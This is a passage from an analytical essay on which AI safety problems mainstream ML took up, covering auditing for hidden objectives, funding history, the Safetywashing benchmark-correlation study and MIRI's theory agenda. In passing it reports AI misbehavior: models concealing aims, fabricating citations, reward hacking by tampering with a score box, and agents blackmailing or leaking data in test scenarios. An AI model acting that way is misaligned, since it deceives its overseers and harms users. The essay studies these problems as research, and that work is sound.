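Mainstream machine learning has taken up interpretability as a whole. The thousands of papers in Toner and Acharya's clusters came largely from researchers with their own scientific and regulatory reasons for the work, and interpretability has since become the largest safety topic at the main conferences. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the safety-motivated community with much of the recent growth, so the mainstream's share of the work may have fallen.

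Researchers have become better at detecting false explanations, and linear probes can detect some dangerous requests with little computation, but no method gives a complete and reliable account of what a large model is doing. The research is better suited to auditing than its original purposes would suggest. Academics developed probes to study language, and Smith and colleagues now expect them to be useful for monitoring advanced models. Mainstream researchers started the field, although safety-motivated researchers did much to shape its current work on circuits and sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

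### Auditing

Auditing has attracted much less mainstream attention. The people who built these experiments mostly worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or safety training programs. Ordinary developers also have a reason to work on auditing, since customers would object to several of the behaviors in *AuditBench*, such as invented citations and fake solutions to programming problems. Critch expected commercial pressure to make interpretability much less neglected by 2030. So far, there is little evidence that this pressure has produced a large mainstream effort to search for hidden objectives.

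The work has advanced quickly since 2025, from a single planted objective to a benchmark with 56 models. But the largest measured gains in *AuditBench* came from better ways of questioning a model, so they show more progress in auditing than in interpretability. Safety-motivated researchers designed these experiments because they worried that a model might conceal its aims.

These experiments address the safety problem directly, but they test auditors on behaviors that researchers deliberately trained into a model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such training changes a small, readable part of the model, which may make the behavior easier to find than one that develops gradually during ordinary training. An auditor of a new model also has no known answer to check against, so if a search finds nothing, either the model has no hidden objective or the tools missed it.

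## Why some problems were taken up and others were not

Safety-motivated researchers still do most of the work on auditing, while mainstream researchers now do the bulk of the work on most of the robustness problems. The table compares all seven cases on the four tests.

| Problem | Attention | Progress | Fit | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Mainstream | Good, mostly from better models and more data | Partial | Mainstream (safety-motivated for wrong goals) |
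| OOD detection | Mainstream | Good on obviously strange inputs, little on similar ones | Partial | Mixed |
| Calibration | Mainstream | Good on familiar data, weak elsewhere | Partial | Mainstream |
| Adversarial robustness | Mainstream | Slow | Partial | Mainstream |
| Reward misspecification | Mainstream for human feedback, unclear for reward hacking | Useful models, but reward hacking persists | Partial | Mostly safety-motivated |
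| Scalable oversight | Mostly safety-motivated | Some, mainly when the judge lacks information | Good | Safety-motivated |
| Interpretability for auditing | Mostly safety-motivated | Fast since 2025, mainly from better questioning | Good, but on planted behaviors | Safety-motivated |

The two problems with the best fit are also the two that the mainstream has not taken up. This is partly because safety-motivated researchers defined them and chose the versions they cared about. But this does not explain why human feedback, which the same people developed, spread so much further than scalable oversight.

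### Customers, benchmarks and models

Critch expected companies to work on whatever they needed in order to sell products. This explains the work on learning from human feedback well, since that method made a small language model more useful to customers than a much larger one. It doesn't explain well why researchers wrote thousands of papers on adversarial robustness, since many companies had good reason not to use robust classifiers. Commercial need seems to explain companies' choice of methods better than researchers' choice of subjects.

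A cheap public benchmark explains more of the interest in adversarial robustness. CIFAR-10 is free, universities can afford to train networks on it, and anyone who improves robust accuracy on it has a publishable result. Low cost also helped weak-to-strong generalization spread to university groups. But training on human feedback spread without such a benchmark. OpenAI hired contractors to judge answers to its customers' requests, an expense that made sense for a company with a product to sell.

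Researchers could not study some problems well until models improved. Debate between language models, for example, gave its first clearly positive results only in 2024. But access to capable models is not enough for a problem to be taken up. Anyone can download a model such as Google's Gemma and train a hidden behavior into it for auditors to find, yet few academics outside the safety community have built auditing experiments.

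### Money from people worried about AI

Safety-motivated funders also tried to draw academics in. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute asked for proposals on making AI more robust or beneficial. Communications of the ACM reported that the call excluded the standard goal of making AI more capable, and that most grants would be between $100,000 and $500,000. Nearly 300 teams applied. That summer, the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* announced that 37 of them would share about $7 million. Most of the money came from Elon Musk, and Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000.

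Two of the projects closely match problems in the table. Thomas Dietterich, then president of the main academic association for AI, proposed algorithms that detect unexpected changes in the world, act cautiously and ask people for help. This was a plan for OOD detection a year before the softmax baseline. Dietterich later created ImageNet-C with Hendrycks. Paul Christiano proposed a system that does what its human operator would have done if consulted. He wanted the operator to be able to oversee the system even in areas too complex for a person to reason about alone, a problem he and others addressed with amplification in 2018.

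OOD detection therefore supports the view that deliberate seeding helped problems get taken up. A safety-motivated funder paid a leading academic to work on it, and a safety-motivated researcher supplied the baseline and several of the tests. But scalable oversight received money from the same program at the same time and remained small. The grants may also have had less effect than they appear to. Dietterich said his grant would launch work on unknown unknowns, but he said so in the funder's own announcement, and the number of applicants suggests that many academics were already interested.

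The U.S. National Science Foundation (NSF) later ran a larger program, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with Open Philanthropy and the foundation Good Ventures. *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research* announced the call for proposals after a year of negotiation and noted that transparency and anomaly detection were eligible. Open Philanthropy gave the program $5 million. In the call, now archived, NSF asked for systems that withstand extreme events and for ways to monitor them for anomalous or unsafe behavior.

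NSF announced eleven awards worth $10.9 million. One team would detect out-of-distribution (OOD) data, and another would keep power systems safe under distribution shift. Several would add safety guarantees to reinforcement learning, and one would generate rare driving scenarios to expose faults in self-driving software. None of the project summaries mentions reward hacking, hidden objectives or tasks that people cannot evaluate. Money from a funder concerned about advanced AI went largely to the kinds of problem that the mainstream had been predicted to take up anyway. The program also came too late to explain why academics took up OOD detection, since one of its projects concerns systems like ChatGPT, which appeared about six years after the softmax baseline.

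### What academics can publish

Academic incentives may explain the pattern of awards. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a forum post, argues that the need to publish forces researchers to find concrete solutions to concrete problems, and that AI safety had too few such problems. One commenter therefore suggested that the safety community create an equivalent of the ImageNet challenge, the image-recognition contest that gave computer vision a common goal, and that academics build the systems to win it.

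Another commenter saw the same incentives as a defect. People who must publish regularly will choose subproblems they can solve quickly and experiments that work on current systems. They may then keep making progress on the subproblem without resolving the difficulty that motivated it. The history of adversarial robustness supports this criticism, since the field spent years studying attacks that keep pixel changes within a fixed limit, which real attackers can ignore. A different commenter warned that universities given money for a chair in AI safety might spend it on work their professors would have done anyway, under a new label.

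A well-defined problem does not always attract academics, either. The same commenter pointed out that mechanistic interpretability had been well defined for at least two years, yet Chris Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI and Anthropic had made a disproportionate share of the progress. The post's author replied that LIME and SHAP, the best-known ways to explain single decisions, came from universities. These examples are compatible, because LIME and SHAP can be tested on almost any model and produce a result for each input, whereas working out one circuit can take months and produces no agreed score.

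### Benchmarks that rise with general capability

Some safety problems might shrink as models improve, without anyone working on them. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested this by checking whether more capable models score higher on safety benchmarks. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

Their method has three steps. First, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU and tests of mathematics, and rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Second, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the benchmarks along which the models differ most. Model i's capabilities score is

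C_i = Σ_j w_j B_ij

where B_ij is its rescaled score on benchmark j and w_j is that benchmark's weight. With two benchmarks weighted 0.71 each, a model one standard deviation above average on the first and two above on the second scores about 2.1. This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results.

Third, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. When there are no ties, this is

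ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models have the same order on both lists except that the top two trade places, Σ d² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. If one list is the reverse of the other, ρ is −100%.

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 40% as low. The table gives some of their results, with every measure arranged so that a higher score means a safer model. The calibration and image results use accuracy on the same task instead of the capabilities score.

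| Area | Measure | Correlation with capability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Brier score | 95.5 |
| Calibration | Root-mean-square calibration error | 20.1 |
| Robustness | Naturally difficult photographs | 97.9 |
| Robustness | Deliberate small pixel changes | −41.8 |
| Robustness | Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4 |
| Human preferences | MT-Bench (conversation quality) | 78.7 |
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY | 88.8 |
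| Scalable oversight | GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 77.7 |
| Honesty | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8 |

The two calibration results differ because the Brier score, the average squared error of a model's probabilities, mixes calibration with accuracy. It is the sum of a calibration error and a second term, p(1 − p), where p is how often the model is right at a given confidence. A model that always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time has no calibration error, but its second term is 0.24. If both figures are 95%, the calibration error is still zero and the second term falls to about 0.05, so the more accurate model gets a much better Brier score. Someone who compared models by Brier score could therefore conclude that scaling had solved calibration.

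More accurate image classifiers were much more robust to photographs that happened to be difficult, but not to deliberate pixel changes. The first result agrees with the finding that accuracy on familiar data usually predicts accuracy on shifted data.

Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined mostly measure capability. They advised safety researchers to leave problems that scaling will fix and work on those that will persist. This advice divides labor between safety and mainstream researchers based on a measurement rather than a guess about other people's motives. By their figures, ordinary mainstream work on better models would have produced much of the robustness to accidental shifts, but not resistance to attackers or lower calibration error.

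The advice works less well for scalable oversight. A model's own score on QuALITY measures capability, but debate experiments use QuALITY to compare ways of helping a judge while holding the models fixed. Ren and colleagues replied to this defense in general terms, arguing that researchers easily abandon such norms and that those who study corrupted images had already drifted away from measures that control for capability.

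A correlation among existing models also cannot show what would have happened without safety research. Every chat model in the sample had extra training to follow instructions. MT-Bench scores might rise with capability partly because that training works better on stronger models, in which case the benefit did not come from scale alone. The correlation was still 64.2% among base models, which lacked this training, so scale probably accounts for a good part of the correlation. The study also does not cover OOD detection or interpretability, because Ren and colleagues left out areas without well-established benchmarks. Hendrycks, who proposed the study, had worked on several of the areas it recommends.

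### Later tests on newer models

Later researchers confirmed that many safety scores correlate with capability, but found the relationship less stable. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks for the same property. More capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behavior. In one common bias test, a model is told only that Maria and John go to the gym together, then asked who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, and a model can miss it through prejudice or poor reasoning. Scores on this test correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

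Refusal was an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and general capability did not fully explain either tendency. Desai and colleagues also found that a shared scoring format, such as having a language model grade free-form answers, was a better predictor of two tests ranking models similarly than a shared subject was. Some of the differences between areas in *Safetywashing* could therefore come from how researchers scored the tests.

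For AI agents, capability predicts success much better than it predicts safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models and measured capability with MMLU and GPQA. More capable models completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60), but they were also more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safe behavior). The second correlation shrank to −0.16 when the researchers expanded that test to 40 models. An apparent trade-off they had found earlier between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, also disappeared when they had eighteen. Ren and colleagues' moderate correlations, which come from 26 chat models, deserve similar caution, though their correlations above 90% are unlikely to be due to chance.

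Wang and colleagues also showed that a program can get a good safety score without distinguishing safe behavior from unsafe behavior. In one benchmark, models judge whether records of an agent's behavior are unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record and is right 52.7% of the time, so its score on the benchmark's main measure is 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527), or 0.69. Five of the 21 real models scored lower.

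*PropensityBench (2025)* reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between users' ratings of a model's general quality and the model's tendency to avoid dangerous actions. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar capability but different developers also differed in safety. Developers' choices may explain this difference, but the comparison cannot prove it. It seems that safe behavior, at least in agents, would not have emerged without deliberate work.

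### The step from neglected robustness to theory

MIRI specialized in problems that nobody could yet solve even in principle and expected the rest of the field to work on the others. Several important problems fit neither part of this division of labor. Mainstream researchers had little interest in reward hacking before 2022, and safety-motivated researchers had to start work on scalable oversight and auditing themselves. Progress on all three came from experiments with trained networks, so even if other people handled robustness, it did not follow that specialists should do theory.

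In 2015, MIRI had described versions of two of these problems, reward hacking and the need for scalable oversight. Its example of the first was a program that receives its score from a box. If the box can be opened and the program searches through enough plans, the best plan is probably to open the box and alter it so that it always gives the highest score. On the second, MIRI noted that rewards from a less intelligent supervisor would not always be enough to make a highly intelligent system behave correctly. MIRI treated both problems as signs of missing theory, but other researchers soon found that they could study them in small experiments.

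A defender of MIRI can reply that its main argument for theory was that people who cannot say how they would solve a problem with unlimited computing power do not yet understand the problem, not that theory was the only work left. Claude Shannon explained in 1950 how a computer could in principle play perfect chess, and Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion, came 46 years later. Deep Blue did not run Shannon's perfect algorithm, but its designers needed his concepts. If alignment requires similar concepts, theory is worth doing however many people work on robustness. This reply avoids the faulty inference, but the case for theory then depends entirely on whether it will be useful.

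In 2017 the head of Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety work estimated about a 20% chance that MIRI's theory of highly reliable agents would significantly help people build aligned systems if it matured while little other alignment research was done. He halved this to 10% because he thought other research could do the job, particularly training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. He doubted that axiomatic descriptions would apply to systems like those of the time, and few AI researchers supported the approach. But he favored continuing to fund some of this work because he thought other researchers and funders were much more likely to neglect it than other alignment research.

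He judged other alignment research more promising than theory, but he did not compare theory with robustness research. His preferred approach depended partly on mainstream work, since he wanted systems to recognize when a situation was unfamiliar or their confidence was low, and then check with people. Developers have since built their most capable systems largely by training on human examples and feedback, so he was right about which approach would apply to them. It is still unknown whether that approach will keep much more capable systems safe. Soares replied that a way to direct a system's reasoning at the right problem would be hard to improvise late in development. He compared early design mistakes to a 1970s decision about how the C programming language stores text, which was still causing security flaws decades later.

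In 2016 MIRI adopted a second research agenda, on machine learning, which suggests that its leaders did not consider theory the only neglected work. The new agenda also weakens the defense that the original division was sound, because only a year after setting out its filters, MIRI had found alignment problems in machine learning that it thought needed its attention.
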